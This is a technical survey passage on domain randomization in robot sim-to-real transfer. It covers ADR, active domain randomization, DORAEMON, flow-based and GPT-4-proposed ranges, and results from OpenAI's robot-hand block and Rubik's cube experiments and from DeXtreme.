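The researchers had set the ranges for the randomized network by hand. They also trained networks with automatic domain randomization (ADR), their algorithm that widens each range when the model performs well at its edge. With about the same training time as the manual ranges, ADR reduced the real-world orientation error for the Rubik's cube from 7.81 to 7.48 degrees, the position error from 6.47 to 6.24 millimetres and the top-face error from 15.92 to 13.83 degrees. For a plain block, the orientation error fell from 5.19 to 5.09 degrees and the position error from 8.53 to 7.85 millimetres.

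These gains are small, and some could be due to chance, since there is no measure of how much results vary between training runs. Akkaya and colleagues also report lower real-world errors with wider ADR ranges, but the networks with wider ranges had trained several times longer. The more certain benefit of ADR is that nobody had to choose the ranges by hand.

With the widest randomization ranges, the Rubik's cube network's orientation error was 15.76 degrees on its own simulated images, twice its error on real ones. The randomization had made the simulated images harder than the real ones. Choosing a network by its simulated error would have ruled out the version that worked best on the real cube.

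### How far to move the camera

A detector can ignore the wallpaper, but it needs the camera's position and angle to locate an object. If a camera turns by 0.1 radians, the limit that Tobin and colleagues used, an object 90 centimetres away shifts in the picture as if it had moved about nine centimetres. A detector can correct for this only if the picture also shows something fixed, such as the edge of the table. Their detectors evidently used such references, since their errors in simulation stayed below half a centimetre even though the camera turned. In a close-up that showed only the object, more training wouldn't remove the error.

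For this reason, engineers usually measure the camera's real position first and vary it only a little. Yin and colleagues calibrated their cameras with printed markers, then adjusted the simulated view by hand until it matched the real image when overlaid. They varied the outside cameras by five centimetres and two degrees, and the camera on the robot's wrist by one centimetre and one degree.

Moderate camera variation helped Tobin's detectors, whose error rose from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres without it. The point at which variation becomes excessive is still unknown. Tobin and colleagues compared their range only with a fixed camera, and Yin and colleagues say they did not tune theirs extensively. The geometry suggests that wide camera ranges do the most harm when precision matters and the image contains few landmarks.

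### Alternatives and what they cost

Another approach is to translate images into one plain, canonical style before the policy receives them. A simulator can render the same scene twice, once with random colours and once in the plain style, and a second network can learn from these pairs to turn the random version into the plain one. The policy then trains only on plain images. However, the translation network still needs randomized training images, and running it on the robot adds delay, which can hurt performance. Yin and colleagues' policy, for example, worked with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, but it began to jitter and performed much worse when they raised the time for computing each action to 60 milliseconds.

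Translation can also go the other way, making simulated images look real. Díez and Aznar warn that a network trained only to produce realistic images may alter or delete an obstacle, which would be disastrous for a policy trained on those images.

Their own method uses two networks, one for simulated images and one for real ones, to compress each image into a short list of numbers. A shared decoder turns either list into a simulated-looking picture, so the method avoids producing realistic ones. This encourages both networks to describe similar scenes with similar numbers. They used 45,225 randomized simulated images and 4,556 real ones, and no simulated image needed a matching real one. The system classified almost 91 percent of real test images correctly, which was better than training on either kind of image alone, and it steered a cheap robot along a corridor. The drawbacks are that someone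 has to collect several thousand real images and that the decoded pictures tend to be blurry.

Depth cameras avoid much of the problem because they measure the distance to each point, which paint and wallpaper don't change. Díez and Aznar describe a later grasping system by Tobin and colleagues that used depth images and trained on randomly generated, unrealistic shapes. It succeeded in 92 percent of simulated grasps on realistic objects it hadn't seen before and in 80 percent of real attempts. But depth cameras cost more than webcams and often misread shiny or transparent surfaces. They also don't record colour, so they can't distinguish the faces of a Rubik's cube.

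Engineers can also scan the real workplace and train the model in a simulated copy of it. Randomization then has fewer differences to cover, but every new or rearranged room needs a new scan. Even a perfect copy contains only one arrangement of lamps, so a model trained there can learn the same false rule about brightness as in the example above.

### A camera-based policy in 2026

Yin and colleagues used visual randomization for assembly tasks with a robot arm, a two-fingered gripper and three colour cameras. They took much of their method from DextrAH-RGB, a 2025 system that grasps objects with a multi-fingered hand. They first used reinforcement learning to train a policy that received the exact positions of all objects. They then recorded 80,000 of its simulated attempts with randomized images and trained a second policy to choose the same actions from those images. They ran only the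 second policy on the real robot.

| Success rate | Inserting a peg | Screwing in a table leg | Inserting a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions, simulation | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Cameras, simulation | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Cameras, real robot | 85% | 56% | 15% |
| Cameras, real robot, first try | 22% | 44% | 6% |

The real-world success rates come from 41 trials with the peg, 55 with the leg and 52 with the drawer. The researchers counted a failure only when a person had to intervene, so the robot could drop the peg and try again. This lenient rule may explain why the peg task went better in reality than in simulation. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded about two percent of the time in each task, but it had far less data to learn from.

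Yin and colleagues write that randomization significantly improved transfer, but they report no real-robot trials without visual randomization. A stage light also kept the real lighting constant, so the trials hardly tested the effect of training under 920 lighting conditions. Policies trained on 10,000 and on 80,000 recorded attempts performed similarly in simulation, but those trained on larger sets transferred noticeably better. This hints that visual randomization helped, because larger sets contain more combinations of textures and lights, but they also contain more varied movements.

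Starting the policy from ImageNet pretraining wasn't enough by itself, since performance dropped considerably when the researchers kept the pretrained image-processing layers fixed and trained only the rest. In the drawer task, the robot had to flip the drawer over before pushing it in. Yin and colleagues found that this task failed because small errors in the simulated arm's movements were enough to spoil the flip, and new textures and lights can't correct those errors.

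## Letting training choose the ranges

Tuning randomization ranges by hand can take months, as Akkaya and colleagues report from their team's work on an earlier version of its robot hand. They developed automatic domain randomization (ADR) to replace manual tuning. Later methods concentrate on the most difficult settings, widen the whole distribution at once, or use a language model to propose the ranges.

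### The ADR algorithm

Suppose a simulator has *d* adjustable parameters. ADR draws each of them independently from a uniform distribution between a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$:

$$p_\phi(\xi) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} U(\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H)$$

At the start, both limits equal the value that the engineers calibrated on the real robot, so there is only one simulator. In about half of the episodes that follow, the program draws all the parameters from their current ranges and trains the policy as usual. In the other half, it tests the edge of a range:

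1. It picks one parameter at random and sets it to its lower or upper limit, with equal probability.
2. It draws all the other parameters from their ranges and runs the policy for one episode.
3. It adds the result to a list for that limit.
4. Once the list contains *m* results, it calculates their mean and empties the list.
5. If the mean is at least $t_H$, it moves the limit outwards by a step Δ. If the mean is at most $t_L$, it moves the limit inwards by Δ. Otherwise, the limit stays where it is.

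Akkaya and colleagues measured performance by the number of targets, such as a given block orientation, that the hand reached in an episode, up to a maximum of 50. They set $t_H$ to 20, $t_L$ to 10, $m$ to 240 and $\Delta$ to 0.02. The policy also learns from the episodes that test an edge.

The step Δ applies to an internal scale, ξ. The program multiplies the calibrated friction by $e^{\xi}$ and the size of the Rubik's cube by $e^{0.15\xi}$, so one step changes friction by about two percent and cube size by 0.3 percent. By the end of training, the simulated cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, around a real width of 5.7. Reaching each limit takes about 50 steps, or at least 12,000 test episodes.

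Testing at the edge of a range makes sense when the task gets harder as the parameter moves away from its calibrated value. Edge tests will miss the most difficult value if it lies in the middle of the range, for example because the robot vibrates strongly at one particular mass.

### ADR entropy

To compare distributions with many different ranges, Akkaya and colleagues use a single number, the ADR entropy. It is the average logarithm of the widths:

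$$\mathcal{H}(p_\phi) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

The entropy is measured in nats per dimension, where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If every range doubles in width, the entropy rises by 0.69. The entropy is negative when the typical width is less than one on the internal scale, and it is minus infinity at the start, when all the widths are zero. Doubling one range and halving another leaves the entropy unchanged, so two distributions with the same entropy can cover very different robots.

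### Three updates of a friction range

The following example uses invented numbers. The calibrated friction coefficient is 0.50, the thresholds are 10 and 20 successes, and for simplicity each step changes the coefficient itself by 0.02.

| Update | Limit tested | Mean successes | New range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper, at 0.50 | 26 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| 2 | Lower, at 0.50 | 22 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 3 | Upper, at 0.52 | 8 | 0.48 to 0.50 |

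With a mean of 15 in the third update, the limit would have stayed at 0.52. A coefficient of 0.52 is almost the same as 0.50, but the mean can still drop from 26 to 8 because the program draws all the other parameters from their own ranges during the test, and those ranges have grown in the meantime. The policy may be struggling with heavier blocks, but ADR narrows the friction range because it was testing the friction limit. It can widen the range again once the policy has learned to handle the heavier blocks.

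### Gradual widening compared with fixed ranges

ADR sets both the final ranges and the order in which the policy encounters new conditions. *Physical AI* describes this as turning randomization into a curriculum, a sequence of gradually harder training tasks.

Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the gradual widening matters once good ranges are available. They used the block task, in which the hand turns a block in its palm to one orientation after another. One policy trained with ADR, starting from zero randomization. Four others trained from scratch with fixed ranges copied from different stages of an earlier ADR run. The entropies of the fixed distributions were −0.881, −0.135, 0.126 and 0.305, so the widest ranges were on average about 3.3 times as wide as the narrowest. All five trained for the same length of time.

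The researchers repeatedly tested the policies in simulators with older, hand-tuned ranges that none of them had trained on. The ADR policy reached a high score much sooner than the others, and training took longer the wider the fixed ranges were. They suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a new policy would never learn, because it would almost never succeed and so would get no useful reward signal. The experiment took place entirely in simulation. The researchers also describe only one ADR run, so it doesn't show how much the result varies by chance.

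Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, later found the same advantage with ten training runs per method. Their method also widens the distribution gradually. It beat fixed full-width ranges on all six simulated tasks, even on tasks where it eventually reached the full width.

Gradual widening has since become a standard feature. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework that runs on graphics processors, supports ADR through a configurable curriculum. Some projects widen the ranges gradually but choose the final ranges in advance. *ADEPT* (2026), which trains robots in dexterous manipulation, widens the ranges within preset bounds whenever the recent success rate exceeds a threshold. The bounds allow an object's mass to vary from half to three times its nominal value.

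### What ADR can't do

ADR measures success only in simulation. If the task gets harder as simulated friction moves toward its real value, the range can stop growing before it reaches that value, and ADR can't detect this. On OpenAI's real robot hand, policies trained with wider ADR ranges transferred better, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

ADR also widens a range whenever the policy performs well enough, whether or not the extra width is useful. In the Rubik's cube simulator, gravity ended up varying from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although real gravity stays at about 9.8. This variation might stand in for other unexpected forces, but ADR can't test whether it does, and some training time goes to conditions the policy will never encounter.

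ADR also treats each parameter separately, so its distribution is always a box. Suppose a hand can hold a slippery block if the block is light but drops it if it is heavy. When ADR tests the slippery edge, half of the blocks might be light, with 40 successes each, and half heavy, with none. The mean is 20, so ADR makes the blocks even more slippery, although the policy fails with every heavy one. It can't exclude just the blocks that are both heavy and slippery. *Physical AI* recommends reporting performance for groups of conditions as well as the overall average, which would expose this failure.

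ADR also needs many episodes. With the settings above, each limit receives one in every 4*d* episodes, so it takes about 960*d* episodes to test every limit once. For 17 parameters, that is more than 16,000 episodes, after which each limit has moved by at most one step.

Engineers still have to choose the list of parameters, the thresholds and the step size, and ADR can't vary an effect that the simulator doesn't model. To help compensate for unmodeled effects, Akkaya and colleagues added disturbances from small neural networks with random weights and used ADR to control their strength.

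### Looking for difficult settings

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) starts with ranges that an engineer has chosen and learns which values within them to use most often. A simple game in which a policy must land a spacecraft softly shows why this can help. The main engine's strength varies from 8 to 20, with a default of 13, and weak engines make the task harder. A policy trained on engines from 8 to 11 performed well across the whole range, while one trained uniformly across it still failed with weak engines.

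In most tasks, nobody knows in advance which settings are hard, so active domain randomization looks for settings that change the policy's behaviour. The program runs the same policy in a randomized simulator and in a reference simulator with default values. A second network, the discriminator *D*, learns to tell from the recorded movements which simulator produced them. A group of small sampling policies, μ, proposes the settings and earns a reward when the discriminator recognizes a randomized simulator:

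$$\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\log D(\text{randomized} \mid \tau)\right] + c\,\mathcal{H}(\mu)$$

Here τ is the policy's trajectory in the proposed simulator. The entropy term, with weight *c*, keeps the samplers from all proposing the same settings. The robot's policy trains only in the randomized simulators and uses the ordinary task reward.

In the landing game, the samplers drew engine strengths almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps. They then drew mostly strong engines until the policy had mastered them, and finally moved to weak ones. The resulting policy performed almost as well as the one trained on the hand-picked range of 8 to 11.

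Mehta and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to push a puck. In most of the training simulators the puck stopped as soon as the arm stopped pushing, but in a quarter of them it kept sliding, which made the task harder. The samplers favored these cases. When the researchers lowered the friction and damping below the training range, the policy trained with these samplers did better than one trained with uniform sampling in all but one test region.

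The real-world test used a small four-jointed robot arm that had to touch or push things. Active domain randomization and uniform sampling each produced five policies, and each policy attempted 25 random goals per setting. The settings differed in the motors' torque or the puck's friction. The policies from active domain randomization performed as well as or better than those from uniform sampling, and their results varied less.

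The method depends heavily on the ranges it is given. When Mehta and colleagues first let the engine strength go down to 6, the samplers concentrated on engines too weak for any safe landing, and the policy learned badly. The researchers had to raise the lower limit by hand, whereas ADR would have moved it back by itself after enough failures. However, they could see from the concentration of samples exactly which part of the range caused the trouble.

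Movement can also differ in environments that the policy handles well. A stronger engine accelerates the spacecraft more for the same command, so a good enough discriminator could detect it even when the policy lands perfectly. The method therefore works best when the remaining differences in movement come mostly from the policy's mistakes.

### Maximizing entropy with a minimum success rate

Tiboni and colleagues return to the problem of finding wide ranges, but they replace ADR's separate edge tests with one condition for the whole distribution. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the distribution with the highest entropy under which the policy still succeeds often enough:

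$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal{H}(p_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\theta,\phi) \ge \alpha$$

*G* is the probability of success when the program draws simulators from $p_\phi$, and α is the lowest acceptable success rate. The engineer defines success, for example as pushing a box to within three centimetres of its target.

The program trains the policy for *K* episodes and then looks for a slightly wider distribution. To estimate how well the policy would do under a new distribution, it reweights the episodes it already has:

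$$\hat G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\xi_k)}{p_{\text{old}}(\xi_k)}\,\sigma(\tau_k)$$

σ is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failure. An episode with a heavy box, for example, counts double if the new distribution would produce that box twice as often. Every episode therefore contributes to every range, and the program needs no separate tests. The estimate is unreliable for very different distributions, so a further condition limits how far the distribution can move in one update. If the success rate falls below α, the program searches for a nearby distribution with a higher success rate, usually a narrower one.

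In a demonstration, a cart had to hold itself still on a slope. If its motor can push with at most half the cart's weight, the cart can stay still on slopes of up to 30 degrees, and no policy can hold it on a steeper one. DORAEMON's distribution widened past the physical limit until failures on impossible slopes brought the success rate down to α. The trained policies still handled all the slopes that were physically possible.

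Tiboni and colleagues set α to 0.5 for their main experiments. Stricter values kept the distribution narrower, and the resulting policies generalized less well. Counting successes limits the influence of impossible settings, because a disastrous failure counts the same as a near miss. If the method used average return instead, a few disastrous failures could stop the widening early.

In six standard simulated tasks, DORAEMON learned faster than ADR and the other methods, generalized better than they did, or both. In two of them, performance later declined as the distribution grew, so the researchers kept the best policy from each run. They also trained a seven-jointed arm to push a box with an unknown centre of mass, randomizing 17 parameters. The comparison below includes LSDR, an earlier method that moves the training distribution towards a target range the engineer chooses.

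| Training distribution | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Average real distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% | 8.1 cm |
| Fixed at full width | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% | 7.4 cm |
| ADR | 30% | 27% | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% | 2.7 cm |

In 30 real-world trials per method, DORAEMON succeeded 18 times and LSDR 14 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The failure of the fixed full-width ranges is much clearer, since all ten policies trained this way learned nothing useful and did worse than policies trained without any randomization.

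Tiboni and colleagues attribute ADR's weaker result to its slow expansion. With far more training, as at OpenAI, its ranges might have grown wide enough, so the experiment is better evidence of how efficiently ADR trains than of how good it can eventually become. DORAEMON also drew each parameter independently in these experiments, a weakness it shares with ADR.

### Learning which combinations to use

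More recent methods can learn correlations between parameters by representing the training distribution with a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its probability density computable. In the earlier example of the slippery block, such a distribution could leave out blocks that are both heavy and slippery without excluding all heavy or all slippery blocks.

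Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, train the flow to favour settings in which the policy earns a high return, and add an entropy term to keep the distribution broad. They report that policies trained this way were more robust than those trained with simpler learned distributions in six simulated tasks and one real one. They also use the learned distribution to help a planner recognize situations the policy was not trained for.

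*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar method to heating and cooling in buildings, where one policy must work in rooms with different thermal properties. The simulator has 25 parameters. The method draws candidate settings uniformly, refines them in a few optimization steps, and weights them. It then fits the flow to the weighted set, which makes the updates more stable than optimizing the flow directly. The distribution expands as the policy improves, and it can represent dependencies between parameters.

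These methods still evaluate the distribution by performance in simulation. A learned correlation therefore shows which parameter combinations suit the training objective, but these may not be the combinations found in real robots or buildings.

### Ranges proposed by a language model

A language model can contribute general knowledge about physics that a simulator's success rate doesn't contain. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used GPT-4 to write the reward function and choose the randomization ranges for a robot. Their procedure has three stages:

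- GPT-4 writes several reward functions, with instructions to include safety terms such as a penalty for excessive motor torque. The program trains a policy with each one in an unrandomized simulator and keeps the best.
- The program changes one simulator parameter at a time and records the lowest and highest values at which this policy still succeeds.
- GPT-4 receives these limits, selects the parameters to randomize and proposes a range for each. It does this 16 times, and the program trains new policies for each proposal.

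The limits from the second stage can be very wide. For a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, they allowed friction coefficients from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then narrowed the ranges with simple physical reasoning. For example, it chose the lower half of the bounciness range because the task didn't involve bouncing.

Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a real Go1, which had to walk along a five-metre track at two metres per second. All the policies in the table used the same reward function, so the differences come from the ranges.

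| Randomization ranges | Average speed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Chosen by human engineers | 1.35 m/s | 4.83 m |
| Full limits from the second stage | 1.43 m/s | 4.33 m |
| Random ranges within those limits | 0.98 m/s | 2.81 m |
| GPT-4, average of 16 proposals | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| GPT-4, best of 16 proposals | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |
| GPT-4 without the limits | 0.09 m/s | 0.31 m |

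GPT-4's proposals produced faster walking than the human ranges, but only when GPT-4 had the limits from the second stage. Without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that the researchers recorded a speed and distance of zero. These failures also make it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorized the published ranges for this robot.

Ma and colleagues treat the full limits as a stand-in for methods such as ADR, which also look for the widest ranges a policy can handle. But the comparison leaves out ADR's gradual widening, and the limits come from a policy that had never trained with randomization. The comparison shows that very wide fixed ranges can make a robot use too much force, but not that GPT-4 chooses better ranges than ADR would.

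In a second task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. The best of the 16 proposals reached 9.39 radians, compared with 3.24 for the human design, but the average was 4.67 and the results varied greatly. The researchers found the best policy by testing all the policies on the real robot, so the average is a better guide to what a single untested proposal would achieve.

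They also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no human design for comparison. The simulator couldn't model the soft ball accurately, but the real robot stayed on it for an average of 15 seconds while loosely strapped to a person for safety.

Ma and colleagues note that their ranges stay fixed during training and suggest adjusting them as the policy improves. They also had no reliable way to choose among the 16 policies in simulation. Each policy had trained on its own distribution, so a high simulated score could simply reflect easier ranges.

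## Robot hands: what randomization achieved

Robot hands made domain randomization widely known. The tasks involved in-hand manipulation, which means moving an object with the fingers of the hand that holds it. In 2018 OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to turn a block this way, and in 2019 it did the same with a Rubik's cube. Other teams have since repeated the block task with cheaper hands and much less computing.

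### Why hands are hard to simulate

OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has 24 degrees of freedom and 20 pairs of tendons. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the simulation of this hand as a rough approximation, even after careful calibration.

One reason is that several fingertips and the palm touch a block at once as the hand turns it, and each contact can stick, slip or break. A small error in the simulated friction at one fingertip changes how the block moves, and therefore where the other fingers touch it next. The simulator also treated all surfaces as rigid, but real fingertips deform. On the real hand, the edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have.

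The tendons cause further errors because the real motors pull on them, while the 2018 simulator applied torques directly to the joints. The two outer joints of a simulated finger moved by about the same amount, but Akkaya and colleagues later found that on the real hand the inner of the two bends first, as in a human finger.

Fingers also block the cameras' view of the object and of each other. In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues used a motion-capture system that tracked small lights on the fingertips and sometimes lost one. They imitated this in training by occasionally freezing a light's simulated position.

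They also left out sensors they couldn't simulate well. The hand's touch sensors measure the pressure of a fluid inside each fingertip, but that pressure also depends on the weather and the temperature, so the policy never received their readings.

### Turning a block in 2018

In each trial, the hand turned the block to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

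For each training episode, the program varied the block's size by up to 5 percent, friction by up to 30 percent, and the masses of the block and the hand's parts by up to 50 percent. It multiplied joint damping by a factor between 0.3 and 3. The researchers also added effects that the simulator lacked, including gear play, delays, lost markers and small random forces on the block.

They then trained four more policies with some or all of this left out, and ran each policy ten times on the real hand. They alternated between the policies so that wear on the hand would affect them equally.

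| Training simulator | Average targets reached | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All randomization | 18.8 | 13 |
| Without sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Without varied physics | 3.5 | 2 |
| Without the added effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| No randomization | 1.1 | 0 |

The added effects mattered as much as the varied physical parameters. With only the simulator's existing settings widened, performance would have been about four fifths lower. Sensor noise made little difference with motion capture because motion capture is very precise, but when cameras located the block, leaving out the noise reduced the average from 15.2 to 5.9 targets.

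Each row represents a single trained policy, and results varied widely between trials. The fully randomized policy reached 50 targets in its best trial and one in its worst. The small gap between the first two rows could therefore be due to chance, but the drop to 3.5 is hard to explain by chance.

Randomization made training take much longer. Without it, a policy learned the task in about three years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours of real time. With full randomization, it needed about 100 years of simulated experience to perform equally well, which took 50 hours on 384 16-core machines and another machine with eight graphics processors.

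The policy averaged 43.4 targets in simulation, more than twice its result on the real hand. It most often dropped the block while tilting the wrist downwards, and a policy trained with that joint locked averaged 26.4. An eight-sided prism was harder, with an average of 7.8 targets. The hand managed only a few turns in a row with a ball. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that they may have needed to randomize the parameters for rolling, or that a rolling object is more sensitive to details such as screw holes.

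### The block again, with automatic ranges

In 2019 Akkaya and colleagues used the block task to compare hand-tuned ranges with ranges that ADR widened automatically. They again ran ten real trials per policy, each with at most 50 targets. The table gives ADR entropy in nats per dimension.

| Policy | Entropy | Training | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges | −0.348 | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
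| ADR, small | −0.881 | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, medium | −0.135 | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 0.126 | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, XL | 0.305 | Longer, more computing | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, XXL | 0.393 | Longer, more computing | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Only the hand-tuned policy and the large ADR policy can be compared fairly, because they trained for the same time with the same computing power and settings, apart from the randomization ranges. The ADR policy averaged 13.3 targets and the hand-tuned policy 2.7, a clear advantage for ADR even with only ten trials each.

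However, the hand-tuned ranges dated from 2018, and the team had not retuned them after changing the hand and the simulator. The 2018 policy also did badly on the altered hand. The comparison therefore shows that ADR beat outdated manual ranges, which is useful because robots change with every repair. It doesn't show that ADR would beat ranges that engineers had just spent months tuning for the same hand.

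The entropies look close together, but they are logarithms. The ratio of the typical range widths of the XXL policy and the hand-tuned one is

$$e^{0.393-(-0.348)} = e^{0.741} \approx 2.1$$

"Typical" here means the geometric mean over all the parameters. The true ratio may be larger, because the entropy of the hand-tuned ranges is an upper estimate. The widths are measured on ADR's internal scale, which is logarithmic for friction. If the highest friction value was twice the lowest, doubling the width on that scale makes the highest value four times the lowest.

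Wider ranges can't account for all of the improvement. From the large to the XXL policy, the typical width grew by only about 30 percent, but the average on the real hand rose from 13.3 to 32.0. The XXL policy also trained for much longer and on more machines. Akkaya and colleagues changed the network, the simulator and the training settings of their best policies along the way, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The small, medium and large policies come from different stages of a single training run, so the ones with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

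For the 2019 work, the team also added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and fitted the model to recorded movements of the real hand. Akkaya and colleagues write that this improved performance significantly. The hand-tuned policy was trained in the same simulator, so the better model doesn't explain why ADR outperformed it.

Simulated scores would have been a poor guide for choosing a policy. The hand-tuned policy scored slightly higher in simulation than the large ADR policy, partly because the test used the hand-tuned policy's training ranges, but it reached only about a fifth as many targets on the real hand.

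### The Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is much harder to simulate than a block. It has 26 outer pieces that press against each other, deform slightly, and jam if one face is out of line when another turns. The simulated cube had 66 degrees of freedom. Akkaya and colleagues first gave its pieces sharp edges, but the cube jammed too easily, so they bevelled every edge by 1.4 millimetres. They calibrated the cube only roughly and relied on ADR to cover the remaining errors.

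An existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, computed which faces to turn. The policy had to carry out the moves by turning the top face 90 degrees or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top.

Each trial started with a solved cube, which the hand scrambled using a fixed sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Scrambling requires the same movements as solving, and it saved the researchers from setting up a scrambled cube correctly each time. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one move or completed 50 moves. Half a scramble meant 22 successful moves and a full one meant 43.

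| Policy | Face angles measured by | Average moves | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, XXL | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The first two policies trained for two weeks each with the same computing power. ADR doubled the average number of moves, but neither policy completed half a scramble. The later successes took several months of training on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. This amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated experience, roughly 130 times the amount used for the block in 2018.

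The XL and XXL policies had nearly the same entropy, 0.467 and 0.479, so their ranges differed in width by about one percent. If the XXL policy's higher score reflects a real improvement, something other than wider ranges caused it. The difference in scores could also be chance, since each policy had only ten trials. The 20 percent success rate is two successes in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

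Cameras found the cube's position and orientation in every test. In the first four rows, a modified cube measured its face angles and sent them to the computer by Bluetooth. In the last row, cameras also estimated these angles, using a cube with a notch cut out of each centre sticker. Motion capture still tracked the fingertips, so the hand never worked from camera images alone.

The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several moves each time, but the researchers didn't measure how much its performance dropped.

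### The dispute over "solving" the cube

OpenAI announced the result under the title "Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, called the announcement misleading. According to *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019), his main objection was that the hand had not learned to solve the puzzle, since a conventional algorithm chose the moves. He also criticized the 20 percent success rate, the modified hand and cube, and the lack of tests with other objects. He found the work impressive but suggested a title about "manipulating" a cube instead.

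Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's co-founder and head of robotics, replied that the team also had results without sensors in the cube, but that they were weaker because of the vision system. When Marcus said that the success rate for a fully scrambled cube without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The published tests support Marcus, because none of the ten trials with cameras reached a full scramble. But ten trials can't establish that the true rate is zero, since a hand that succeeds ten percent of the time would fail all ten about a third of the time.

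The Next Web reported in October 2019 that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had spoken of "bad faith criticism". Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but objected to "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of presenting it.

In their announcement, Akkaya and colleagues name Kociemba's algorithm and give both success rates, 60 and 20 percent. But they don't mention that they measured both rates with a cube containing sensors, which they present only as a prototype on the way to a regular cube. A reader could easily conclude that the hand had achieved these rates with an ordinary cube. They somewhat undersell the hand on difficulty. No position of the cube needs more than 26 quarter turns, and almost all need fewer, so a typical solution would be shorter than the full test.

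The objection to the word "solving" doesn't affect the findings about randomization, because those concern only the movements. Marcus's point about other objects is relevant, since the team trained separate policies for the block and the cube. The results show that a policy can transfer to one real object after a great deal of training on simulated versions of it, but they don't show that the hand had become skilful in general.

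### DeXtreme: a cheaper hand and less computing

OpenAI's experiments were too expensive for most laboratories to repeat. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) used an Allegro Hand for the block task. It has four fingers and 16 motor-driven joints, and costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow Hand. Three ordinary colour cameras located the block, without motion capture or an enclosure to control the lighting. Training with ADR took 2.5 days on eight graphics processors.

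Their version of ADR started from manually chosen ranges. It widened the range for the cube's friction from 0.3–0.9 times the nominal value to 0.01–1.6 times, and raised the maximum probability of a late update to the cube's position from 5 to 47 percent. Mass and size kept their original ranges because the simulator couldn't change these properties during a run.

The fingers often covered so much of the cube that the camera system's estimate suddenly jumped. During training, the researchers therefore replaced up to 30 percent of the cube's reported positions and orientations with random ones, so that the policy would learn not to rely on every reading.

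Handa and colleagues tested two policies on the real hand, one trained with ADR and one with hand-tuned ranges, running ten trials of each per day for three days. The ADR policy averaged between 20.8 and 27.8 targets per trial, depending on the day, and the hand-tuned policy between 10.0 and 14.8. The table lists each policy's average over all 30 trials alongside OpenAI's results.

| Work | Hand | Cube located by | Ranges | Training time | Average targets |
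|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | Shadow | Cameras | Hand-tuned | 50 hours | 15.2 |
| Akkaya and colleagues, XXL | Shadow | Motion capture | ADR | Months | 32.0 |
| Handa and colleagues | Allegro | Cameras | Hand-tuned | 34 hours | 12.2 |
| Handa and colleagues | Allegro | Cameras | ADR | 60 hours | 25.1 |

OpenAI stopped every trial at 50 targets, while the Allegro Hand once reached 112. With the same limit, the Allegro Hand's ADR average would be 21.4. Its task was also harder, because its targets could be in any orientation, whereas OpenAI's always had one face pointing straight up. When the Allegro Hand had to hold each target orientation for a third of a second, it still averaged about 19.

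These trials support ADR more strongly than OpenAI's block comparison in one respect, because the researchers had tuned the manual ranges for the hand they tested. The hand-tuned policy often got stuck with the cube in one position, which the ADR policy could usually get out of. But the ADR policy trained for nearly twice as long, although the hand-tuned policy had already stopped improving.

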